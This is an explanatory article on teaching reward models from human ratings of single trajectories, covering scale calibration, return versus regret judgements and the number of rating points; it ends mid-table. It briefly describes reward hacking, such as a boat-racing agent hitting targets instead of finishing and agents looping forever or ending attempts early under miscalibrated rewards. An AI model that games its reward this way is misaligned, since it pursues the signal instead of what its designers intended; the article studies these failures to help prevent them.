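# Rating single trajectories on a scale to teach a reward model, and how to calibrate the ratings

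## How a reward model learns from ratings of single trajectories

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to maximize the total of these numbers. For a board game, the reward function can simply return 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. For many other tasks nobody knows how to write a good reward function, so researchers try to learn one from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. One such judgement is a rating, in which a person watches a single piece of behaviour and scores how close it came to the best possible, using a fixed scale such as 0 to 10.

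### Why the reward comes from people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot's reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures "clean table" will often give high reward to behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes a boat-racing agent that learned to hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish, because hitting them gave more reward.

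*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) reports the same result with a physical robot, a five-fingered hand that had to learn to lift a small box filled with metal bars. With a hand-written reward for total fingertip force, the hand learned to pick the box up but not to keep it in its original orientation. It learned to do both when the reward was learned from an expert's ratings of its grasps.

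People could also demonstrate the task and let the agent infer the reward, but this works badly for tasks that people cannot do themselves, such as steering a robot with dozens of joints and a body very unlike a human's. In *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) therefore have the expert score trajectories instead of demonstrating the task, much as a judge can score an Olympic routine without being able to perform it.

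Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a human judge to reward in person. The solution is to collect a modest number of judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and use its predictions as the rewards.

### The training loop

Suppose a robot arm has to press a button. One attempt gives a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$ that the agent passes through. A *segment* is a short stretch cut from a trajectory, often one or two seconds of video. The *return* of either is the sum of the rewards along it,

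$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. A *reward model* $\hat r$ is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and gives a reward, and that has learned to do so from human judgements. Those judgements come in two kinds here. A *rating* is one rater's judgement of one trajectory or segment on a fixed scale, given without a second one beside it. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two trajectories or segments is better.

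With ratings, the loop runs like this:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy, and the software records the trajectories.
2. The software picks one trajectory or segment and plays it to a rater.
3. The rater gives a rating, and the software stores it together with the trajectory.
4. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its predicted returns explain the stored ratings: high returns for what the rater liked, low ones for what the rater disliked.
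5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's output as if it were the real reward. The agent then makes new attempts, and some of these go to the rater.

Step 4 is difficult because the rating covers the whole trajectory, while the reward model has to assign a number to every step without any information about which steps earned the rating. Fitting still works because the return is the sum of the step rewards and similar steps appear in many trajectories. If attempts in which the arm hovers over the button keep getting better ratings than otherwise similar attempts in which it doesn't, the model can fit those ratings only by giving the hovering states more reward. This assumes, as Burchfiel and colleagues state, that the expert's score approximates the sum of the expert's own hidden rewards, which isn't true of a rater who judges an attempt entirely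 by its last second.

Returning from step 5 to step 1 matters because early attempts are mostly bad. A reward model fitted only to them has no data on good button presses, so its predictions for those are guesswork. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training also kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. In each of three trials, the grasping robot made 150 grasps, and the software requested a rating from the expert only when the reward model was uncertain enough. It requested 6 ratings in the first trial and 12 in the second. In the third, a thumb joint broke and the hand had to find a different grip. This led to outcomes that the earlier ratings didn't cover, and the number of requests rose to 27.

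A reward model can also be trained offline. People rate a fixed set of trajectories once, the reward model trains once on those ratings, and the agent then trains with the finished reward model. The raters never see what the agent learns to do from it.

In either version, the ratings cover very little of what the agent goes through. In a user study in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), participants gave about 14 ratings a minute for half an hour, each for one 50-step clip. That makes roughly 420 clips, or 21,000 steps. The agent trained for 4 million steps with rewards from the model, about 190 for every step a person watched. Random errors in the ratings may average out when the model is fitted, but a consistent distortion in how someone uses the scale does not, and it affects the rewards across all 4 million steps.

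### From single actions to whole trajectories

In the early work, people judged a program's moves instead of rating trajectories. In *TAMER* ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch a program play Tetris and send approval or disapproval after its moves. By its third game, the program cleared about 66 lines. The self-taught programs in their comparison had reached 5 lines or none by then, although some went on to clear hundreds of thousands after thousands of games.

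A TAMER agent takes whichever action it predicts will earn the most immediate approval from the trainer. It does not add up future approval because, as Knox and Stone (2009) explain in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the trainer has already considered where the move will lead. A TAMER signal therefore differs from a trajectory rating, and applying findings about one to the other requires some care. The TAMER trainer's button press arrives late and may refer to the last move or the last several. A clip rating clearly refers to the whole clip, but the fitting procedure has to divide the credit among the steps.

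In 2014, Daniel and colleagues asked for a single score between −1000 and +1000 for each finished grasp. Two 2016 papers treated such scores as a general source of reward functions, one by Burchfiel and colleagues and the other, *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning*, by El Asri, Piot and colleagues. The latter group pointed out that an expert can also score a system's old logs long after they were recorded. Comparisons became successful from 2017 on, but White and colleagues later returned to rating single clips, using a small number of classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They gave the approach its present name, rating-based reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the human rater with a model that can interpret images and text.

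### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose six attempts at the button, A to F, have true returns of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The true return is the return under the reward function that the designers would have written if they had known how. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that there may be no such function when the goal is a matter of taste. This example assumes there is one so that errors can be measured against it.

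Christiano and colleagues fit their reward model to comparisons with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ as

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat G(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat G(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat G(\sigma^2)},$$

where $\hat G$ is the predicted return, in their case without discounting. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' Elo scores gives the chance that one beats the other.

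The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. B beats A with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) \approx 0.88$, and F beats E with the same probability. Adding 100 to all six returns changes no prediction, so the comparisons don't determine the reward scale's zero point. Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to an average of zero, which is fine for many purposes. But the person who made the comparisons had no way to report that A and B are both hopeless and that E and F are both good. White and colleagues want ratings mainly because they provide this information. A rater can distinguish the two pairs by giving A and B a 0 and a 2, and E and F an 8 and a 10.

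### What kind of number a rating is

That only helps if an 8 can be taken at face value, and it is not obvious what the face value is. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by which changes to the numbers leave the information intact. On an *ordinal* scale only the order means anything, as with the hardness of minerals, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. On an *interval* scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the standard example; a formula of the form $x' = ax + b$ converts one into the other, and "twice as hot" has no meaning on either. A *ratio* scale, like length, has a true zero as well, and only multiplication by a constant leaves it intact. Stevens warned that a mean taken on an ordinal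 scale is wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, while conceding that people take such means all the time and often learn something. (Statisticians still argue about the scheme; Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using it as a guide for data analysis.)

Now let three people rate the six attempts from 0 to 10.

| Attempt | A | B | C | D | E | F |
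|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rater 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The raters agree on the order, except that rater 3 ties A and B. They differ in their *rating function*, the rule by which each of them turns perceived quality into a point on the scale. Rater 1 reports the return itself. Rater 2 reports 5 plus half the return, which is a linear rescaling of rater 1's ratings, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Rater 3 mostly preserves the order but not the sizes of the differences. The improvement from A to B adds nothing to rater 3's rating, while an equally large improvement from E to F adds 5 points.

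Reinforcement learning maximises an *expected* return, which is a mean, so the warning about means applies to training. Suppose one policy always produces attempt D, and another produces A half the time and F the other half. Their true average returns are 6 and 5, so the first policy is better. It also has the higher average under rater 2's numbers (8 against 7.5), but under rater 3's it has the lower one (2 against 5). A reward model that reproduced rater 3's numbers perfectly would therefore train the agent to prefer the second policy, even though rater 3 never rated a worse attempt above a better one.

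Rater 2's habits pass this test and are harmless when all attempts last equally long. But rater 2 gives 5 points to an attempt with a return of zero, and the reward model has to account for those points in the rewards it predicts. If it spreads them over the steps as a small constant bonus, an agent whose attempt ends when it presses the button can get more reward by delaying the press.

Published methods assume different levels of measurement. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, treat ratings as ordinal and require only that trajectories in a higher class get higher predicted returns. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) adds a model that predicts ratings as plain numbers, because a loss that treats them as separate classes ignores their order. The ordinal reading is more cautious and would be safe with rater 3,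 but it still needs *calibration*, meaning that a given point on the scale stands for the same quality at all times and for all raters. Kharyal and colleagues assume this in their proofs, where each rating class corresponds to a fixed range of returns, without noise.

### Three ways for a rating to shift

Rater 1 might not give attempt D a 6 again next week, or after an hour of watching better attempts. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, though they had not tested this. White and colleagues list fatigue and wandering attention as an open problem for ratings. If standards do rise with the agent's skill, an early 6 in the stored data will stand for a worse attempt than a late 6, and a reward model that ignores the date will treat the two as equal.

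A rating may also depend on context, even when almost no time has passed. D could look excellent right after A, A and B, but mediocre right after E and F. Metz and colleagues treat all human feedback as conditional on a "feedback state", which includes what the person knows, how tired they are and what the interface shows them. A rater who sees one clip at a time still remembers the previous ones.

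Raters also apply the scale differently. Rose, White and colleagues (2025) observe in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* that how much two trajectories can differ and still get the same rating depends on each user's own standard. Kharyal and colleagues report substantial variation between the participants in their own study. In the table, rater 2 gives attempt A a 5, and rater 3 gives attempt E a 5. When their ratings are pooled, A (a 5 from rater 2) comes out ahead of D (a 2 from rater 3). The pooled data can therefore teach the reward model that A is better than D, even though both raters think D is better.

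## What "close to optimal" asks the rater to judge

Two raters can use the scale in the same way and still disagree about a clip, because "how close did this come to the best possible?" can mean two things. One rater may score the return, which is how much the agent achieved. Another may score the *optimality gap*, which is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done from where it started. These two measures can rank a pair of clips in opposite orders.

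### Return and optimality gap

The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that an optimal agent would collect on average from that state onwards. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define the gap of a segment that starts in state $s_0$ and ends $H$ steps later in state $s_H$ as

$$\Delta = V(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H)\Big).$$

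The bracket holds what the agent collected plus what it could still collect afterwards. Subtracting it from the value at the start leaves what the agent threw away. (In practice the optimal values are usually unknown, so Metz and colleagues use the estimates of well-trained expert agents.)

Without discounting, a segment X that starts in a state with value 4, collects 3 and ends in a state with value 1 has a return of 3 and a gap of 4 − (3 + 1) = 0. Segment Y starts in a state with value 12, collects 5 and ends in a state with value 3, so its return is 5 and its gap is 12 − (5 + 3) = 4. A rater who scores achievement puts Y above X, but one who scores closeness to optimal gives X full marks, since no agent could have done better from its starting state, and marks Y down for losing a third of the available value.

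Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a case in which most people would probably prefer the clip with the smaller gap to the one with the higher return. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return, because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the crash happens after the first clip ends. But the first clip also has a large gap, because the car goes from a safe position to a hopeless one.

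The conflict disappears when every attempt starts in the same state and the rater watches it to the end. No reward remains to be collected after the end, so the gap is $V(s_0)$ minus the return. Since $V(s_0)$ is the same for every attempt, ranking by gap and ranking by return give the same order. An experimenter who resets the robot arm before each attempt and shows the whole attempt therefore doesn't need to know which judgement the rater is making to interpret the ranking. The difference matters when clips are short or attempts start in different states.

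How much the return and the gap differ also depends on the task. Metz and colleagues found that the return and the negative of the gap are almost equal in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks make simulated bodies run, hop or swim. A body that is running steadily is in about as good a position after 50 steps as before, so the values of its starting and ending positions nearly cancel, leaving only the rewards. The return and the gap differ more in games with sparse reward, where most steps earn nothing. Most clips from these games have a return of about zero, but the gap can still separate a clip that sets up a later score from one that wastes time.

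This limits what the usual benchmarks can show. White and colleagues used simulated raters on a walker and a quadruped, and computed the ratings from the true return. Metz and colleagues also base ratings on the return in their main experiments, sorting returns into ten equal bins. When they add noise to the ratings, it is still random noise around the return. A method could do well on such tests and still fail with raters who judge by the gap.

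### Decisions and luck

The formula above is flawed when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. Gambling earns 0.5 on average, so it is the right choice and the starting state has value 0.5. If the agent gambles and loses, the formula gives a gap of 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5. If it plays safe, which is the wrong choice, the gap is only 0.5. If it gambles and wins, the gap is 0.5 − 11 = −10.5, which would mean it did better than optimal.

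Knox and colleagues avoid this by measuring each decision before its outcome is known. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, and $V^*(s)$ for the optimal value. The *regret* of a segment is the sum over its steps of

$$V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t).$$

The gamble now has a regret of zero whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. Regret equals the undiscounted optimality gap when chance plays no part. When it does, a rater has to choose between judging the decision and judging the outcome, and a request to rate "closeness to optimal" does not specify which.

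### What people seem to judge

Knox and colleagues tested whether return or regret fits people's preferences better. They taught participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van loses a point or two per step, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned the rewards as sums of money and drove the van themselves before comparing pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

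The researchers then measured how well each model predicted people's choices, using cross-entropy loss (lower is better). Guessing scores 0.69, the return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. Roughly, the regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of 57% and the return model 54%, so neither predicts individual choices well, but the regret model is clearly better. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which return alone cannot explain.

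This evidence comes from comparisons in a game without chance, and it applies to ratings only by analogy. A rater who sees a single clip needs a standard to judge it against, and two obvious candidates are the best the agent could have done from the start of the clip and the agent's usual behaviour.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people do use the agent's usual behaviour as a standard. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step they moved a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at zero. The dog's moves followed a script. In its first two runs it was "bad" (it walked straight through the green cells), "alright" (it avoided them but took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted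 path). In the third run every dog took the detour. The feedback on the first step of that run was:

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

So people rewarded a step from a dog that used to be bad and punished the same step from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the *advantage function* of the agent's current policy $\pi$,

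$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ are average returns if the agent carries on with its present policy instead of the optimal one. It measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent normally does.

The middle row doesn't fit this explanation well, though. A dog that has always taken the detour and takes it again is doing what it normally does, so its advantage should be about zero, yet the feedback was clearly negative. It also wasn't significantly different from the feedback to the formerly good dog, which had got worse. It's plausible that people praised the bad dog for improving but judged the other two against the shortest path. If so, people mix the two standards, and the mixture depends on how good the agent is.

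Feedback relative to the current policy causes no problem for an algorithm that uses it immediately. MacGlashan and colleagues built such an algorithm, COACH, which changes the policy directly in response to each signal, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of it converges if the feedback equals $A^\pi$. With such feedback, trainers praise a good action less as the agent adopts it, and they criticize an action they had praised as an improvement once the agent learns a better one.

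A reward model fitted to stored ratings treats them all as measurements of one fixed quantity. TAMER makes the same assumption about feedback, and MacGlashan and colleagues show how that assumption can fail. They trained a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. That single reward was smaller than the total of the earlier rapid rewards, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying until driving forward had the higher estimate.

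The dog and the robot received feedback on single actions, but a rating like "good for a beginner" seems at least as natural for a full attempt as for a single step.

### Fitting gap ratings as if they were returns

Suppose now that the rater reliably judges by the gap, while the learner assumes that ratings reflect return. The numbers that the fitting procedure then assigns to the steps are not rewards. They approximate the *optimal advantage*,

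$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. Its sum over a segment is the regret with the sign reversed.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out the consequences of this mistake for comparisons. In one of their examples, the true reward is −1 for every step, in any direction, until the agent reaches a goal, so any two-step segment has a return of −2. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. A segment with both steps away from the goal therefore has a regret of 4.

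Using these numbers as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. In every state the best action earns 0 and no action earns more, so the best possible total from any state is 0, and an agent can reach it only by taking an optimal action every time. Learning can also be faster, since the agent doesn't have to reach the goal to find out which steps were good. In the 2023 experiments an agent needed fewer attempts to learn from an estimated optimal advantage than from the true reward, although the training data were simulated comparisons that followed regret. In principle the agent needs no further training, because it can pick the action with the highest number in each state.

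The proof requires the best action in every state to earn exactly 0. Comparisons do not guarantee this because they do not fix the zero point, so the fitted rewards may all be off by the same constant. Suppose the constant is 1.5 in the goal task. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5, so an agent that walks back and forth earns 1 on each round trip and never has to finish. If the constant is −1.5, every step earns a negative reward, and the agent might prefer any quick ending, even a crash.

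Knox and colleagues checked this on small grid tasks. They predicted that the learned policy would avoid ending the attempt if some loop back to the same state had a positive total, and seek an ending if all loops had negative totals. Treating the learned advantage as a reward gave different results from acting on it directly in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. As a remedy, they suggest that the segments people compare include zero-reward steps after an attempt ends. In their tests, this moved the best action's number closer to 0, though not all the way.

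Ratings of the gap offer a simpler remedy in principle, because the top of the scale has a known meaning. Suppose a rater gives each 50-step clip 10 minus its gap. If the learner treats a rating of 10 as a return of 10, each step of a perfect clip gets an average reward of 0.2. In a task where a wasted step adds only 0.1 to the gap, going round in circles still gets a reward of 0.1 per step, so the agent has a reason not to finish. Subtracting 10 from every rating before the fit fixes this, since perfect clips then total 0 and all others total less. But this works only if the rater gives optimal behaviour a 10. If the rater never goes above 8, subtracting 10 gives even perfect steps a negative average reward, and the agent has a reason to end its attempts early.

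### The rater's idea of the best

The top of the scale has a fixed meaning only if the rater knows what optimal behaviour would have achieved. Knox and colleagues noted in 2022 that the regret model assumes this knowledge, and that the assumption will hold less well for people with less expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out from most squares, and the regret model still fitted people's preferences better than the return model did.

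A rater's general optimism cancels out when they rate a segment, but misjudging how hard one particular situation was distorts the rating. Suppose a rater thinks segment X's starting state was worth 7, which is 3 too high. If they also overestimate the end state by 3, they see a gap of 7 − (3 + 4) = 0, which is correct. If they judge the end state correctly, they see a gap of 7 − (3 + 1) = 3 and give a perfect segment a mediocre rating. A complete attempt has no end state to offset the error, so all of it stays in the rating. But the error is the same for every attempt from the same start, so it doesn't change their order.

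That is true only while the rater's idea of the best stays the same. Attempt D from the earlier example has a return of 6. If a rater believes the best possible return is 8, D's gap is 2. After the rater sees attempt F reach 10, the gap becomes 4, and D gets a lower rating even though neither D nor the way the rater converts gaps into points has changed. Such a change in the rater's idea of the best is likely during training because the agent keeps producing behaviour that the rater has never seen. (Recent clips can also shift a rating while that idea stays the same.) Metz and colleagues describe a similar problem with their simulated raters. A segment that is better than the expert gets a negative gap, which they convert into a high score. A person using a 0 to 10 scale can't go above 10, so an attempt that beats the imagined best gets the same rating as one that equals it.

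The bottom of the scale has no natural meaning at all. A gap can't be smaller than zero when the values are right and chance plays no part, but it can be as large as the task allows. A delivery van that drives around forever loses points without limit. Someone has to decide what a 0 stands for, and "the worst possible" is a poor choice if it puts every realistic attempt between 9 and 10. When researchers need a scale for their own results they often use random behaviour as the lower reference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, score a policy $\pi$ as

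$$\frac{V^\pi - V^{U}}{V^* - V^{U}},$$

where $V^U$ is the average return of an agent that picks its actions at random. Random behaviour gets 0, optimal behaviour gets 1, and anything worse than random is negative. A rater could use the same two reference points after watching some random attempts.

### Wording the question

People can judge by return, regret or improvement, so it makes sense to ask for the one that the learner assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with comparisons in the delivery game. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?". A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should encourage judgement by return, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should encourage judgement by regret.

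With nine people in each group, the question about outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards return. The question about decision-making caused a smaller shift that was not significant. Reward functions learned from either group's answers still led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the control group's. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by how things turned out, but it moved them significantly towards regret.

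Training people had a stronger effect. Participants who learned to calculate return or regret, and practised with feedback, followed the rule they had been taught much more closely. In a different game, those trained on return still followed it more closely than untrained people did, but those trained on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is hard to calculate. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already matched regret more closely than the return-trained group matched return. This suggests asking for regret in plain words, without the arithmetic, though the evidence for any particular wording is thin and none of it comes from ratings.

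For ratings of single clips, the corresponding questions would look like this:

| Question to the rater | What a careful answer measures | What it can teach | Where its zero lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good was this clip? | Unclear, probably a mixture | Depends on the rater | Unknown |
| How much did the agent achieve in this clip? | Return | The reward itself | "Achieved nothing" |
| How close did the agent come to the best it could have done from where it started? | Optimality gap | Which actions are best | The top mark |
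| How well did the agent decide, whatever the outcome? | Regret | Which actions are best, even with chance | The top mark |
| Was this better or worse than the agent usually does? | Advantage over the current policy | How to improve that policy | The agent's present level, which moves |

The third column holds only if the ratings measure achievement in equal steps. If the prize in the earlier gamble were 9 instead of 11, the outcomes would keep their order, but the agent should play safe. Knox and colleagues point out in the 2022 paper that even error-free comparisons of these outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. Ratings that are only ordinal have the same limitation. Ratings with equal steps distinguish the cases because they record how much better winning is.

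Ratings can also fix the zero point of the reward, which comparisons by return leave open. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step adds 5 to the return of a 50-step clip, which changes how well the return fits a rating taken literally. The method of White and colleagues does not use this information, because it rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest one in the rated data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step raises all the returns equally, and the rescaling removes it. The zero point is then as arbitrary as with comparisons, and the top of the scale stands for the best clip in the data, which may be far from optimal.

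Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward function with the right optimal policies, provided that the learner also assumes the comparisons were made that way. If adding a constant to the reward changes which actions are best, it also changes the regrets, so the comparisons can reveal it. A rating gives information that a single comparison lacks, because a top mark from a reliable rater means that every action in the clip was optimal, while a tie between two clips may mean that both were equally bad.

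Gap and regret ratings don't show how much reward was available. Segment X gets a 10 for collecting everything available from a state worth 4, and so does a perfect clip from a state worth 400. The optimal advantage is also specific to one environment. If someone moves the button or blocks the usual path, different actions become optimal and the old ratings become misleading, whereas a reward for pressing the button would still be right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both return and regret. The learner can learn from return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. For ratings, this would mean asking two questions about each clip and storing the answers separately.

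## Choosing the number of points, the labels and the reference examples

After deciding what to ask about a clip, designers have to decide which answers the rater can choose from. White and colleagues gave participants in their user study two classes, while Daniel and colleagues gave their expert a range from −1000 to +1000.

### How much one rating can carry

A rating on a scale with $n$ points carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The maximum is 1 bit for two points, about 2.3 for five, about 3.5 for the eleven points from 0 to 10, and about 6.7 for a slider from 0 to 100. A rating reaches this maximum only if all points come up equally often and the rater makes no errors.

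Uneven use lowers the limit to the entropy of the ratings,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ratings at point $i$. If a rater gives 80% of clips the lowest of five points and 5% each of the others, a rating carries at most 1.1 bits, hardly more than on a two-point scale with even use.

Errors further reduce the information a rating carries. Suppose equal numbers of clips belong at each of the eleven points, and the rater picks the right point half the time and each neighbouring point a quarter of the time. At the two ends, which have only one neighbour, the rater picks the right point three quarters of the time. A rating then carries about 2.1 bits about where the clip belongs, roughly as much as an error-free rating on a four-point scale.

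Adding points to a rating scale doesn't by itself lose information, because researchers can merge points afterwards, though they can't split them. A finer scale does harm only if it makes the rater slower or less careful, or if the fitting procedure works poorly with many classes.

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected experiments on how many levels of a stimulus people can identify when they judge one at a time. Listeners rarely confused two or three tones, but with more tones the mistakes increased until extra tones added no information. The limit was about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six pitches without error. It was 1.9 bits for the saltiness of water and about 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. These stimuli varied in only one respect, and Miller noted that people can identify more of them when they vary in several. A clip of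 a robot arm varies in many, so these limits don't carry over directly. Still, a rater probably can't reliably distinguish a 62 from a 64 on a 100-point scale.

Later work on questionnaires supports a similar range. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on one with 101 points. Scales with two to four points did relatively badly on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven points. People's repeated ratings tended to agree less on scales with more than ten points.

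### Two points, a handful, 0 to 10, or a slider

A two-point scale is quick to use and suits tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* tests two, three and four classes with an AI model as the rater. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where success is easy to see, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open. Four did worse on both tasks. People may also rate more consistently with two options. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) collected feedback on a robot task from two groups of crowdworkers, and the group using a numerical scale labelled the same data less consistently than the group with two options. The numerical feedback still helped learning once the researchers handled it properly.

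A two-point scale gives a near miss and a hopeless attempt the same rating. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this on three simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained reward models on whole attempts labelled by success or failure, five levels of progress, or continuous progress. Agents learned significantly more slowly with the success-or-failure model than with the other two, which did about equally well. Lee and colleagues chose five levels partly because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale, but this experiment couldn't test that because the labels came from the simulator.

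A scale from 0 to 10 is familiar and leaves room to record small improvements. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had a few people use it to score full attempts at pressing a button, and each person trained a good policy with about 300 scores. But errors of less than one point are enough to put many similar attempts in the wrong order. In simulations, Liu and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points and rounded the scores to the nearest half point. The rank correlation with the correct scores, which is 1 when the order is identical, fell to about 0.8. With errors of about 0.9 points, it fell to 0.65.

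With a slider, designers don't have to choose the number of points in advance. (*RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes an interface whose slider researchers can set to anything from two positions to a fine scale.) But people who can answer anywhere from 0 to 100 tend to pick multiples of 5 or 10, so they use far fewer points than the scale offers, and the number they use differs between raters. The best-known evidence for sliders comes from comparing two trajectories, whereas someone rating a single clip has no second trajectory to measure it against. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), people used a slider to show how much they preferred one trajectory to another, and robots learned more from this than from a strict choice.

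Researchers who collect fine ratings often make them coarser later. Lee and colleagues took human progress scores from 0 to 100 from an existing dataset and converted them to five levels. Researchers can also turn an AI rater's coarse levels into a finer score because, unlike a person who clicks once, the model gives a probability for each level. In one set-up in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), the model chooses among 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% complete, and the researchers average the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 50% a probability of 0.6 and 75% a probability of 0.4, the score is 60.

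### White and colleagues' test of two to eight points

White and colleagues ran the most direct test of the number of points with a human rater, in a small experiment. One of them rated clips of the Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, on seven scales, from 2 points to 8, with three training runs for each scale. The agents did better with 3 to 7 points than with 2 or 8. They suggest that a rater can give each point a concrete meaning when there are few points, but becomes inconsistent when there are too many.

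That is plausible, but the experiment is very weak evidence for it. It had a single rater, who also helped design the method, and only three runs, in a field where results vary a lot from run to run. The upper limit is especially doubtful, because going from seven points to eight raises the maximum information by only 0.2 bits, and it's hard to see why that would confuse an expert.

In White and colleagues' simulations, which divided the possible range of returns into equal classes, more points helped on the Walker task and hurt on the Quadruped task. The simulated rater made no mistakes, so rater confusion can't explain the Quadruped result. The finer ratings also contained at least as much information as the coarser ones. For example, if six classes divide the range equally, merging the lower three and the upper three gives exactly the two-class ratings. The harm must therefore have come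 from how the method used the ratings. White and colleagues suspect the placement of the class boundaries. Rose and colleagues instead point to uneven use of the classes, since most ratings come early in training, when the agent acts almost randomly.

Rose and colleagues then repeated such simulations with different settings of the learning method. Their results allow 22 comparisons between six classes and two on each task:

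| Task | Settings in which six classes beat two |
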